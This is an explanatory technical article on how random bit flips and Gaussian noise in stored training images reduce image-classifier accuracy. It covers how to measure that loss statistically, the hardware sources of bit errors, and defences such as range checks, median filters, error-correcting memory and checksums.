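# Random bit flips and Gaussian noise in training data: accuracy loss and defences

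## Training data, random corruption and how accuracy loss is measured

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Errors in those examples can make it less accurate. A failing memory chip may turn a stored 0 into a 1, an error called a bit flip. A poor sensor may add Gaussian noise, random errors that follow the bell curve, to every value it records. Someone with access to the files may do either on purpose. The practical questions are how much accuracy the trained classifier loses and how to recover it.

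Random corruption usually reduces accuracy only slightly when it is unrelated to the class. Corruption that is linked to the class, such as the same pattern of specks on every cat image, can cause a model to lose nearly all its accuracy.

### How a classifier learns and how people test it

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, and outputs ten scores, one per class. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which training adjusts.

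The adjustment needs a measure of error, the loss. A function named softmax first converts the ten scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The cross-entropy loss on one example is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 yields 4.6, so confident mistakes weigh most. Over a training set of $n$ examples, with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the training loss is the average

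$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta$ for the network's output and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. Training a network follows the same recipe as training simpler models, as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains: write down a loss, then lower it by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the training program takes a small step the opposite way, many thousands of times. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. One full pass over the training set is an epoch.

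Researchers usually measure a network's success by its accuracy on a held-out test set, which is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. A low training loss is weak evidence on its own, because a large network can memorise its training examples, including bad ones. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) says that any reliable statement about performance requires test data that is independent of the training data.

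### The corruption model

Random corruption affects a fraction ε of the examples in a clean training set, called the corrupted fraction, chosen at random regardless of class. A fault or a person replaces each chosen input $x$ with a damaged version $x'$ and leaves the label $y$ unchanged. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 means that 5,000 of the 50,000 training images are damaged.

For bit flips, the severity of the damage is the bit error rate $p$, the probability that any one stored bit of a chosen example changes. For Gaussian noise it is the noise level σ:

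$$x' = x + \sigma z,$$

where $z$ holds one random number for each pixel value, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 moves a typical value by about a tenth of the full range.

The noise here is sample-wise, meaning that each example gets its own random draw, independent of the example's class. Class-wise noise applies the same pattern to every example of a class, so a network can learn to predict the label from the pattern.

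Fraction and severity are separate dials, and a phrase like "10% corruption" leaves open which one it describes. Flipping 1% of the bits in every image changes as many bits as flipping 10% of the bits in a tenth of the images. The first leaves no image intact, though, while the second leaves nine in ten untouched. The training loss shows why that distinction has consequences. It splits into two parts,

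$$L(\theta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L_{\text{corrupt}}(\theta),$$

and the gradient splits the same way. As long as ε is well below 1, the clean part dominates. The corrupted part need not even pull against it: with correct labels and sample-wise noise, it too falls when the network recognises the right class in a degraded picture.

### Corrupted inputs, labels, weights and test images

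Published results on "noise" or "bit flips" in neural networks often concern something other than training inputs, and their numbers do not carry over.

Wrong labels are the problem most closely related to corrupted inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change labels and keep the inputs from attacks that change inputs and keep the labels. A label flip assigns an example the wrong label, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat. Despite the name, it doesn't flip any bits in the picture. The network learns from a clear image with a wrong label, whereas random noise gives it a degraded image with the right label.

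Corrupting a network's weights is a different problem from corrupting its training data, because it changes the network directly, usually after training. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) cites an earlier measurement in which random errors in 2,600 of a CIFAR-10 network's 2.5 million parameters reduced accuracy by at most 5%. The paper also tests single bit flips in trained networks and finds some that do far more harm. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that sharply reduces accuracy on several networks and datasets by flipping a very small number of well-chosen sign bits, which determine whether a weight is positive or negative. There is no reason to expect a flipped bit in a training image to do comparable damage, because each image contributes only one fifty-thousandth of the CIFAR-10 training loss, while a weight affects many of the network's predictions.

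A network may also encounter noise only in use, after training on clean data. In an evasion attack, someone deliberately alters the input at test time. A network may do badly on noisy test images yet lose almost no accuracy on clean test images after training on noisy ones. Training on noisy data may even help a network handle noise in use, but testing it only on clean data does not measure this benefit.

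### Integrity, availability and who might be responsible

In information security, altering data violates its integrity, but definitions of data integrity vary. One definition in the *data integrity* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers change, destruction or loss in an "unauthorized or accidental manner", which includes corruption by a faulty disk as well as deliberate tampering. Other definitions in the same entry mention only unauthorised alteration.

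Researchers who study attacks on machine learning use "integrity" more narrowly. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) had spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. They define an integrity attack as one that gets hostile input past the filter, and an availability attack as one that makes the filter block so much legitimate input that it denies service. These definitions don't suit a classifier of animals and vehicles, which has no hostile class. Later definitions depend on how the attack affects normal operation. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call an attack an availability violation if it compromises normal operation, and an integrity violation if malicious activity escapes detection while normal operation continues.

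Their framework inspired the one that NIST now publishes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. There, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs as an availability attack. They reserve "integrity" for poisoning that causes errors on a small set of targets, such as images that carry a hidden trigger.

A person who adds noise to a tenth of a training set therefore violates the integrity of the data and, if accuracy falls across the board, also mounts an availability attack on the model. Berghoff and colleagues, who work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, acknowledge this mismatch in a footnote but keep the usage because the research area has adopted it. Usage still varies, and *Are You Tampering With My Data?* (2018) refers to "integrity attacks on the training data". The NIST taxonomy covers only deliberate interference, so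 it excludes memory faults, even one that produces the same training set, and so the same network, as a saboteur would.

Training data could plausibly be corrupted by accident or by malice. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, warns that third-party data may contain inaccuracies by mistake or by design. It advises those who receive the data to guard against insiders and network intruders, and to use checksums to detect changes in storage or transport. Hardware faults and failing sensors are also plausible sources of corruption. Random damage is more to be expected from a fault than from a capable attacker, who could have more effect with each altered file by computing optimised poison, examples designed to do the most harm.

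### Measuring a loss of accuracy

Accuracy loss is the drop in accuracy on clean test data when a network is trained on corrupted data instead of clean data. Its unit is the percentage point, so a fall from 95% to 93% is a loss of 2 points. The test set has to be clean in both cases because corrupted test images could also lower accuracy, and the result would then combine that effect with the effect of the corrupted training data.

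A second comparison is with the deletion baseline, the accuracy that a network reaches when it trains on the uncorrupted examples alone. It separates the loss from having fewer clean examples from the harm done by the corrupted ones. As an invented example, suppose a network reaches 95% when trained on 50,000 clean images, 93.5% when a fifth of them are corrupted, and 94% when trained on only the 40,000 that remain clean. Of the 1.5 points lost, 1 point comes from having fewer clean images and half a point from training on the corrupted ones. If the network had reached 94.5% with the corrupted images included, keeping them would have been better than deleting them. The baseline is also the best accuracy to expect from deletion, since a perfect filter would leave exactly those 40,000 images. How real networks trained on corrupted data compare with the baseline depends on the fraction of examples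 corrupted and the severity of the corruption.

All these figures carry sampling error, because a test set is a finite sample. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and the test set holds $N$ independent images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0022,$$

or 0.22 points at 95% accuracy on 10,000 images. For two models tested on separate samples, the error of the difference is larger by a factor of √2, about 0.31 points. The conventional 95% threshold is 1.96 times that, so a gap below roughly 0.6 points means little. With only 1,000 test images the threshold rises to 1.9 points.

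Researchers can detect smaller differences by testing both models on the same images, because images that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model classifies correctly and $c$ the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is close to $\sqrt{b+c}/N$ when the gap is small. Pairing helps in practice because networks share many of their mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, $b+c$ would be about 950 at 95% accuracy, and pairing would make no difference. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree on a share of inputs roughly equal to their error rate. Here that is about 500 images, so $b+c$ is at most about 500 and the threshold falls to 0.44 points or less. The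 improvement will be smaller if corruption changes which images a network finds hard.

Two models with the same accuracy can give different answers on the same test point, as *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) illustrates. A study that records only each model's overall accuracy lacks the per-example results needed for a paired test.

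Training is also random because the starting weights, the order of the data and any random cropping or flipping of images differ from run to run. Jordan trained the same kind of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports results for 500 random seeds on the same dataset, with accuracies near 90.5% as common as accuracies near 91.0%. A single clean run and a single corrupted run could therefore differ by half a point even if the corruption had no effect.

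Most of this spread is luck with particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in two, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other. The variance in true accuracy was about twenty times smaller than the variance in test scores. Averaging over runs quickly reduces this luck. With a spread of 0.15 points per run, five clean and five corrupted runs on the same test set lower the threshold to about 0.2 points, and fifteen of each lower it to about 0.1. These thresholds apply to those 10,000 images, and a claim about new images needs a somewhat wider margin because models trained on clean and corrupted data may tend to misclassify different images.

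Using the 0.15 figure for other experiments would be risky. With 4 epochs instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and Jordan found much larger real differences between runs when training was unstable or when training and test data came from different distributions. Training on corrupted images and testing on clean ones is a similar mismatch, so the corrupted runs need their own estimate of spread. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language model fine-tuning, the variance from training was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. Small training sets also increase the spread. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, so an average of eight runs still has a standard error of about 1 point.

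Fixing the random seed does not guarantee identical results, because parallel operations on a graphics processor can finish in a different order each time. A good experiment repeats the whole procedure, including the random choice of which examples to corrupt. *Revisiting Batch Norm Initialization* (2021) addresses an unrelated question about network design, but its method is a workable model. It uses 15 seeds per setting and reports the mean, the standard deviation and a paired significance test.

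A study with few runs is likely to miss a small accuracy loss, so failing to detect a difference does not show that the corruption was harmless. Equivalence testing, the subject of *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), requires evidence that any loss is negligible. The experimenter chooses in advance a loss too small to matter, say 0.3 points, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger one.

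## Bit flips in stored training examples

The harm from a flipped bit depends on its position and on the encoding, the rule that turns stored bits into a number, a letter or a class. One flip in an uncompressed 8-bit image alters at most one pixel, while one flip in an array of floating-point numbers can produce a value so large that training fails. Unless stated otherwise, the flips in this section are random and independent of class.

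### The arithmetic of an 8-bit pixel

An 8-bit value $v$ runs from 0 to 255 and is a sum of powers of two, from 1 for the lowest bit (bit 0) to 128 for the highest (bit 7). Flipping bit $k$ adds $2^k$ if the bit was 0 and subtracts $2^k$ if it was 1, so the squared change is $4^k$ either way. If each bit flips independently with probability $p$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v'-v)^2\big]\approx p\,(1+4+16+\dots+4^7)=21{,}845\,p.$$

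This is exact when averaged over all 256 grey levels, and a close approximation for any single level when $p$ is small. The top bit contributes 16,384 of the 21,845 (75%), the next bit 19%, and the four lowest bits together 0.4%.

In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) derive the same sum, $(4^B-1)/3$, for integers of any length $B$ when studying errors in network weights. A $B$-bit integer has a range of about $2^B$, so the root-mean-square error is roughly $\sqrt{p/3}$ of the range, whatever the length. A 16-bit medical scan that uses its full range therefore has about the same error, relative to that range, as an 8-bit photograph with the same bit error rate.

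If each bit flips with probability $p$ = 1%, about 246 of the 24,576 bits in a CIFAR-10 image flip. Each of the image's 3,072 colour values has 8 bits and stays unchanged with probability $0.99^8$, or 92.3%, so the flips alter 7.7% of the values on average. The root-mean-square error over all the values is $\sqrt{218}$, or 14.8 grey levels, which is 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Bit error rate $p$ | Flips per CIFAR-10 image | Values altered | Root-mean-square error, grey levels | Same, on the 0 to 1 scale |
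|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5 | 0.08% | 1.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 0.8% | 4.7 | 0.018 |
| 0.5% | 123 | 3.9% | 10.5 | 0.041 |
| 1% | 246 | 7.7% | 14.8 | 0.058 |
| 10% | 2,458 | 57% | 46.7 | 0.183 |

Only about 31 of the 246 flips at $p$ = 1% hit a top bit, but they cause most of the error. Each one changes a colour value by half the range, so a dark 20 becomes 148 and a bright 200 becomes 72. Usually only one of a pixel's three colour values changes, so the picture gets scattered specks of the wrong colour.

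Gaussian noise of equal power changes far more values than bit flips do, but rarely by as much. With σ = 0.058, it alters about 97% of the values by at least one grey level, mostly by less than 30, and causes a change of more than 64 levels about once in 22 images. Bit flips at 1% leave 92% of the values intact but cause about 31 changes of roughly 128 levels in every image. A median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, is therefore well suited to removing the specks that bit flips produce.

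Bit flips and Gaussian noise of the same power could also affect a network differently. The first layer of an image classifier commonly computes weighted sums over patches of 3 by 3 pixels, or 27 colour values. At $p$ = 1%, 76% of these patches contain no top-bit flip, whereas Gaussian noise slightly alters every patch. The weighted sums have nearly the same error variance in both cases, but bit flips concentrate it in a minority of patches.

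Flips also reduce image contrast. The average corrupted value is $(1-2p)\,v+255p$, so contrast falls by 2% at $p$ = 1%. At $p$ = 50%, every value is uniformly random, so no information about the original image remains.

### Floating-point numbers, compressed files, text and labels

Training programs commonly convert pixels to 32-bit floating-point numbers, and some people save the converted arrays. Each number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set a power of two, and 23 mantissa bits that hold the digits. *Terminal Brain Damage* gives the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. A flip in the 16th mantissa bit changes it to 0.15625828, and a flip in the highest exponent bit changes it to 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, about 5 × 10³⁷. Shorter formats have the same weakness. In *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) show one flip turning 0.33 into 21,840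 in a 16-bit format.

For pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of flipping the highest exponent bit depends on brightness. A black pixel, stored as 0, becomes 2. A typical value in between is multiplied by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A white pixel, stored as 1, becomes infinity. Rescaled data can also contain values between 1 and 2, which become "not a number" (NaN), the format's code for an undefined result.

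One such value can ruin a training run. The network multiplies the huge input by its weights, and the sums overflow to infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or multiplying it by zero, gives NaN. The batch's average loss and gradient then become NaN, and the next update writes NaN into the weights. The earlier argument that one image in 50,000 has little influence fails here because it depends on the image's loss being of ordinary size. The CIFAR-10 training set holds 153.6 million colour values, each with one highest exponent bit. Even at $p$ = 10⁻⁷, about 15 of those bits flip if every image is exposed, and one or two if ε = 0.1.

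A valid pixel lies between 0 and 1, so a simple remedy is to test for undefined or out-of-range values before training. *EDEN* (2019), a study of running neural networks on unreliable memory, provides evidence that such a test works, although it examined errors in the weights and in the inputs to each layer rather than in training files. Setting implausible values to zero raised the tolerable bit error rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ across eight 32-bit networks, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Zeroing also worked better than moving a bad value to the nearest allowed one.

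Some floating-point errors pass a range test. A value between 0.5 and 1 has six exponent bits set to 1, and flipping any of them divides the value by at least four, which leaves a dark speck. In an 8-bit pixel, only one bit changes the value by half the range when flipped. At the same bit error rate, bright areas are therefore damaged more in a floating-point array than in an 8-bit one, even after the range test.

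Bit flips affect compressed files differently. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks and normally writes them with codes of varying length. A flip can turn one code into another of a different length, so the decoder starts reading the next code in the wrong place. The damage may stay within a block or garble much of the picture. PNG files carry checksums, and a decoder may reject the whole file when one fails.

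A compressed file of 100 kilobytes has 800,000 bits, so at $p$ = 10⁻⁶ it has a 55% chance of containing at least one flip. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 1.2 million bits and would contain about one flip at that rate, probably too faint to notice. Compression can therefore turn a tiny bit error rate into a large fraction of badly damaged images. Files that no longer open are easier to handle, since losing them has the same effect as deleting those examples.

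Squared error is a poor measure of the damage bit flips do to text and category codes. Flipping the lowest bit of the first letter turns "cat" into "bat". If a dataset stores words as numbers in a vocabulary list, a flip changes the number to that of an unrelated word or to one that is not on the list. Category codes have the same problem, because neighbouring codes need not stand for similar categories.

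Labels are category codes as well. The binary version of CIFAR-10 stores each example as one label byte (0 to 9) followed by 3,072 pixel bytes. Averaged over the ten classes, three of the label byte's eight bits produce another valid label when flipped. The other five produce a number above 9, which a program can reject. If errors at $p$ = 1% affect whole records, about 3% of the affected examples get a wrong but valid label. These are label flips, which the corruption model used here otherwise excludes.

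### Networks trained or tested on images with flipped bits

Few studies directly examine bit-flipped training images. *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework* (2023), which injects faults into data for a chemical-analysis application, notes that researchers have investigated few systematic methods for evaluating training data. The most closely related experiments study errors that either occur at a different time or take a different form.

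The study closest in form is *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* by Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021). It is mainly about errors in weights, but they also flipped random bits in 8-bit CIFAR-10 images. In one set of tests, they put errors only in the test images, leaving the weights and training images clean, and drew 50 random error patterns per image. A standard network's error rate rose from 4.2% on clean images to 11.1% at $p$ = 0.1% and 23.7% at $p$ = 0.5%. At $p$ = 0.1%, about 25 bits flip per image, three of them top bits, so a few large pixel errors are enough to mislead a network that has never trained on them.

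Stutz and colleagues compared a network trained with bit flips in its input images to one trained without them. Both networks also had random errors in their weights during training, at a rate of 1%. Adding input flips at $p$ = 0.1% raised the error rate on clean test images from 4.62% to 5.50%, an accuracy loss of 0.9 points, but lowered the error rate on test images with flips at $p$ = 0.5% from 22.4% to 9.1%.

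In a second pair of settings, with weight errors at 0.1%, the clean error rate was 4.46% without input flips, 4.94% with flips at $p$ = 0.1% and 4.74% with flips at $p$ = 0.5%. These figures come from only 1,000 test images, so the differences, including the unexpectedly lower error at the higher flip rate, are within sampling error.

The experiment also differs from a damaged dataset because Stutz and colleagues injected errors during training. The same picture could acquire new specks each time the network used it, whereas a damaged file contains the same specks in every epoch. Fresh errors should tend to average out, but a large network might memorise fixed ones. The loss of 0.9 points is therefore a guide to the likely scale of the loss from stored corruption, not a direct measurement of it.

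Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) studied much heavier damage in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They corrupted every training image (ε = 1) but kept the labels and the test images clean. They replaced each pixel, with probability $r$, by a uniformly random grey level. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters), which all contain small greyscale images in ten classes. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

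At $r$ = 0.75, where a person can barely recognise the pictures, accuracy was still about 80 to 90% on MNIST and 70 to 80% on the other two datasets. It did not fall towards the 10% expected from guessing until $r$ approached 1.

Replacing pixels with random values resembles flipping bits. Flipping a bit with probability $p$ is equivalent to redrawing it at random with probability $2p$, because half of all redraws leave it unchanged. Replacing a pixel redraws its eight bits together. Replacing a fraction $r$ = 0.75 of pixels therefore flips 37.5% of all bits. Because these flips are clustered, a quarter of the pixels stay intact, compared with only 2% if bits flipped independently at the same rate. The loss of contrast is identical in both cases, and the noise power is similar.

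The theory in the same paper suggests that the clustering matters little under heavy corruption, because only the mean and variance of the noise affect the signal that the network learns. Tahmassebpur and colleagues show that a very wide network trained on nearly pure noise reduces to a simple rule: assign a test image to the class whose average training image it most resembles. Random errors cancel in an average over thousands of images, and the faint class pattern remains. For $n_c$ training images per class and $d$ pixels per image, their formula implies

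$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\propto(1-r)\sqrt{n_c\,d}.$$

Four times as many images per class thus make up for halving the part of each image that survives.

This robustness may not extend to photographs, because averaging many photographs of dogs produces a brown blur, whereas an average of many handwritten zeros still looks like a zero. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with a third of their bits flipped would probably do considerably worse than networks trained on equally corrupted MNIST images. Still, the experiment suggests that light, class-independent flips in a small fraction of a training set are very unlikely to be disastrous, provided the values stay within range.

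*R2F* (2021) placed random bit errors in the weights, inputs, outputs and hidden values of 8-bit networks after training. Top-five accuracy, the share of examples for which the right class was among the network's top five guesses, changed little at bit error rates below 5 × 10⁻⁶. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ it fell by between 3.7% and 6.0%, depending on the network. Because the errors were all introduced at once, it is impossible to tell how much of that loss came from the inputs.

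### The larger figures for flipped weights

The most alarming results on bit flips come from flipping bits in a network's weights rather than in its training data. *Terminal Brain Damage* examined 19 trained networks and found that each had at least one weight in which a single bit flip reduces accuracy by more than 90%. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, two chosen flips reduce the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by 99.8%. Both percentages are relative to the original accuracy, so a 90% drop for a network that starts at 84% is about 76 percentage points.

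These results are for the worst bits in the network, and random flips in weights usually do far less damage. In *Maximal Brain Damage*, up to 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy for many of the networks. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) simulated 19,800 bit-flip trials on image-analysis networks for spacecraft, and most single flips had a negligible effect.

The encoding matters for weights as it does for pixels. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, bit flips in 32-bit floating-point weights did harm by causing sudden jumps in a weight's value. Using low-precision weights instead reduced the share of vulnerable weights in an MNIST network from about 50% to 1 or 2%. Qin and colleagues stored weights in a 16-bit format with a limited range, and MNIST accuracy fell from 99.6% without errors to 99.5% at a bit error rate of 0.1% and 97.0% at 1%. In *Outstanding Bit Error Tolerance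 of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks*, Hirtzlin, Bocquet and colleagues (2019) report that the CIFAR-10 accuracy of networks with single-bit weights fell from 87.6% to 86.9% at a bit error rate of 1%.

The 90% figure therefore does not apply to training data, and the small share of one image in the training loss is only one reason. An 8-bit pixel cannot jump to 10³⁷, although an unchecked floating-point pixel can. A flipped weight also acts on a finished network, where nothing counteracts it, while a flipped pixel acts during training, when the network is still learning from the other examples. *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, a web page about the same research as *Terminal Brain Damage*, makes a similar contrast, citing earlier work in which attackers found it extremely difficult to reduce accuracy by more than 10% with malicious training data. That limit does not hold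 for corruption linked to the class, but random pixel flips have no such link.

### Sources and rates of bit errors

Bits flip in working hardware for several reasons. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023) describes strikes by neutrons and alpha particles, which come from cosmic rays or the chip's own packaging. Memory cells also become unreliable when the supply voltage is low or when they are read too quickly. An attacker can cause flips through Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip to disturb nearby cells.

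The highest measured rates come from memory that engineers run at low voltage to save energy. Static memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside a processor, has a minimum voltage at which tests find no errors. Stutz and colleagues report that the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops below this minimum, and that a network able to withstand a rate of 1% would save roughly 30% of the memory's energy. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites a rate of 1% for another SRAM chip at reduced voltage, and 10% or higher for DRAM, the main memory of most computers.

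Newer storage technologies involve a similar trade-off between energy use and errors. Hirtzlin and colleagues measured the bit error rate of resistive memory, which stores a bit as high or low electrical resistance. The rate was below 0.0001% with strong, high-energy write pulses, about 0.01% with weaker ones and 3.3% with the weakest.

None of these figures applies to an ordinary server at its rated voltage, which should have far fewer errors. A bit error rate of 1% in stored training images would therefore point to unusual hardware, a serious fault or deliberate tampering rather than routine wear.

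Real errors also cluster, contrary to the assumption of independent flips. Bacellar and colleagues list stuck cells, failed rows and bursts among the faults that their formula does not cover. In *EDEN*'s tests on trained networks, the worst losses came from faults that ran along columns of the memory chip, because many of the data's top bits happened to share a column. Flips can also be more frequent in one direction. Lower voltage made 1-to-0 errors more common in DRAM, which would darken bright pixels and leave black ones unchanged.

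Clustered errors can even make corruption depend on class. Many image collections keep each class in its own folder. If a folder's files sit together on a failing disk, the errors may damage that class far more than the others, and evidence about class-independent corruption no longer applies.

Error-correcting memory repairs most isolated flips. It stores extra check bits with each word of data, and the pattern of mismatches among them shows which bit is wrong. A common scheme, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), repairs one flipped bit in a word and detects two but cannot repair them. Qin and colleagues put the extra storage for error correction at 10 to 20% in non-volatile memory, which keeps data without power.

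How well SECDED works depends strongly on the error rate. The CIFAR-10 training images occupy 1.2 billion bits, or 19.2 million words of 64 bits. At $p$ = 10⁻⁶ about 1,200 bits flip, but the expected number of words with two or more flips is only 0.04, so SECDED would almost certainly repair everything. Stutz and colleagues calculate that 13.5% of words contain at least two flips at $p$ = 1%. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.6 million words that SECDED cannot repair. Servers can use stronger codes such as Chipkill, but Bacellar and colleagues mention that small, battery-powered devices often cannot support it. Such devices may be the ones that collect the training data.

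Error correction works only on changes that happen while the data is in the protected memory. If a person or a faulty program writes a wrong value, the hardware computes valid check bits for that value and later reads it back without reporting an error. Detecting such a change requires a checksum of the original file.

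## Gaussian noise added to training inputs

In the published measurements, adding Gaussian noise with σ up to about 0.1 to every training image lowered an image classifier's accuracy on clean images by at most about three percentage points, and sometimes by no detectable amount. Stronger noise can reduce accuracy much more, especially if it hides faint features that separate the classes well. The noise in this section is drawn separately for each training example, and the labels stay correct.

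### Clipping and averaging

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so a program that adds noise to images normally clips the result:

$$x' = \text{clip}(x+\sigma z,\;0,\;1).$$

Clipping replaces pixel values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) defines its training noise this way. At σ = 0.1, clipping hardly ever affects a mid-grey pixel. But a black pixel can only get brighter, so its average value rises to 0.04 at σ = 0.1 and to 0.20 at σ = 0.5. White pixels darken by the same amounts. At σ = 0.5 the average gap between black and white therefore shrinks by 39%, so the picture loses contrast as well as gaining speckle.

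Noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, so it partly cancels when a network adds the pixels together. If the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ, the noise in the average of a 4 by 4 block has standard deviation σ/4. Broad shapes can therefore remain detectable when noise hides fine texture.

### The penalty that small noise adds to the loss

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out how small input noise changes what a network learns. The argument starts from the loss on one example, treated as a function of the input, $\ell(x)$. For small σ,

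$$\ell(x+\sigma z)\approx \ell(x)+\sigma\, z\cdot\nabla\ell(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,z^{\top}H(x)\,z.$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each input value, and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which measure how fast those slopes change.

The next step is to average over many draws of the noise. Each component of $z$ has mean 0, so the slope term vanishes. The product of two different components also averages to 0, while the square of one component averages to 1. Only the diagonal entries of $H$ remain, and their sum is the trace:

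$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x+\sigma z)\approx \ell(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr}H(x).$$

If only a randomly chosen fraction ε of the examples carries noise, the extra term applies to that fraction alone, and the training loss becomes

$$L_{\text{noisy}}(\theta)\approx L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\overline{\operatorname{tr}H},$$

where the bar denotes an average over the training set. Training on noisy inputs is thus roughly equivalent to training on clean inputs with a penalty.

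The form of $H$ determines what the penalty discourages. For a network with one output $f$, a target $t$ and the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(f-t)^2$, the trace is

$$\operatorname{tr}H=\|\nabla f\|^2+(f-t)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

Bishop shows that the part of the penalty containing $f-t$ drops out at the minimum. A sufficiently flexible network with plenty of data predicts the average target for each input, so its errors at that input average to about zero. The remaining part is the squared steepness of the output, so the penalty favours networks whose output changes slowly as the image changes.

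The cross-entropy loss gives a similar result. With two classes, let $q$ be the predicted probability of one class and $a$ its log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The remaining penalty is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,q(1-q)\,\|\nabla a\|^2$. For a given $\|\nabla a\|$, it is largest near the boundary between the classes, where $q$ is close to 1/2.

In linear regression, adding Gaussian noise of any size to the inputs is exactly equivalent, on average over the noise, to penalising the slope of the output, provided nothing is clipped. The output $w\cdot x$ has slope $w$, the weight vector, so the penalty is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w\|^2$. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that this is ridge regression, a standard method that keeps weights small.

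Under this approximation, the effect of the noise depends only on the product εσ². Noise of σ = 0.1 on a tenth of the images has the same effect as σ = 0.032 on all of them, and doubling σ is equivalent to quadrupling the fraction. The approximation also suggests why light noise may reduce accuracy so little. Bishop shows that the weights shift in proportion to the penalty. If the clean weights were already the best possible, a small shift would reduce accuracy only in proportion to its square. If they were overfitted to a limited training set, the shift could even raise accuracy, which is why people originally added noise to training data.

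### Fresh noise and stored noise

In data augmentation, the training program draws new noise every time it uses an image, which is the procedure Bishop had in mind. Stored noise, like the bit flips in a damaged file, stays the same in every epoch. Random cropping and mirroring do not replace it with new noise, because they move it along with the picture.

*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) proves that, for a simplified network, adding noise becomes equivalent to a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noise draws per example tends to infinity. With a single draw, the slope term $\sigma z\cdot\nabla\ell$ does not cancel for each image. A network can then lower its loss on a stored image by responding to that image's particular noise, which is a form of memorisation.

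A linear model with far more training examples than weights can memorize little of the noise in individual examples, because the same few weights must fit all of them. For such a model, noise that is added once and stored has nearly the same effect as noise that is redrawn each time an example is used. An image network may have millions of weights and only 50,000 training images, which gives it more capacity to memorize stored noise.

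Large networks can memorise much of their training data even when the noise keeps changing. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with fresh noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of equally noisy test images, so it had evidently learned much that applied only to the training images. Fixed noise should be even easier to memorise.

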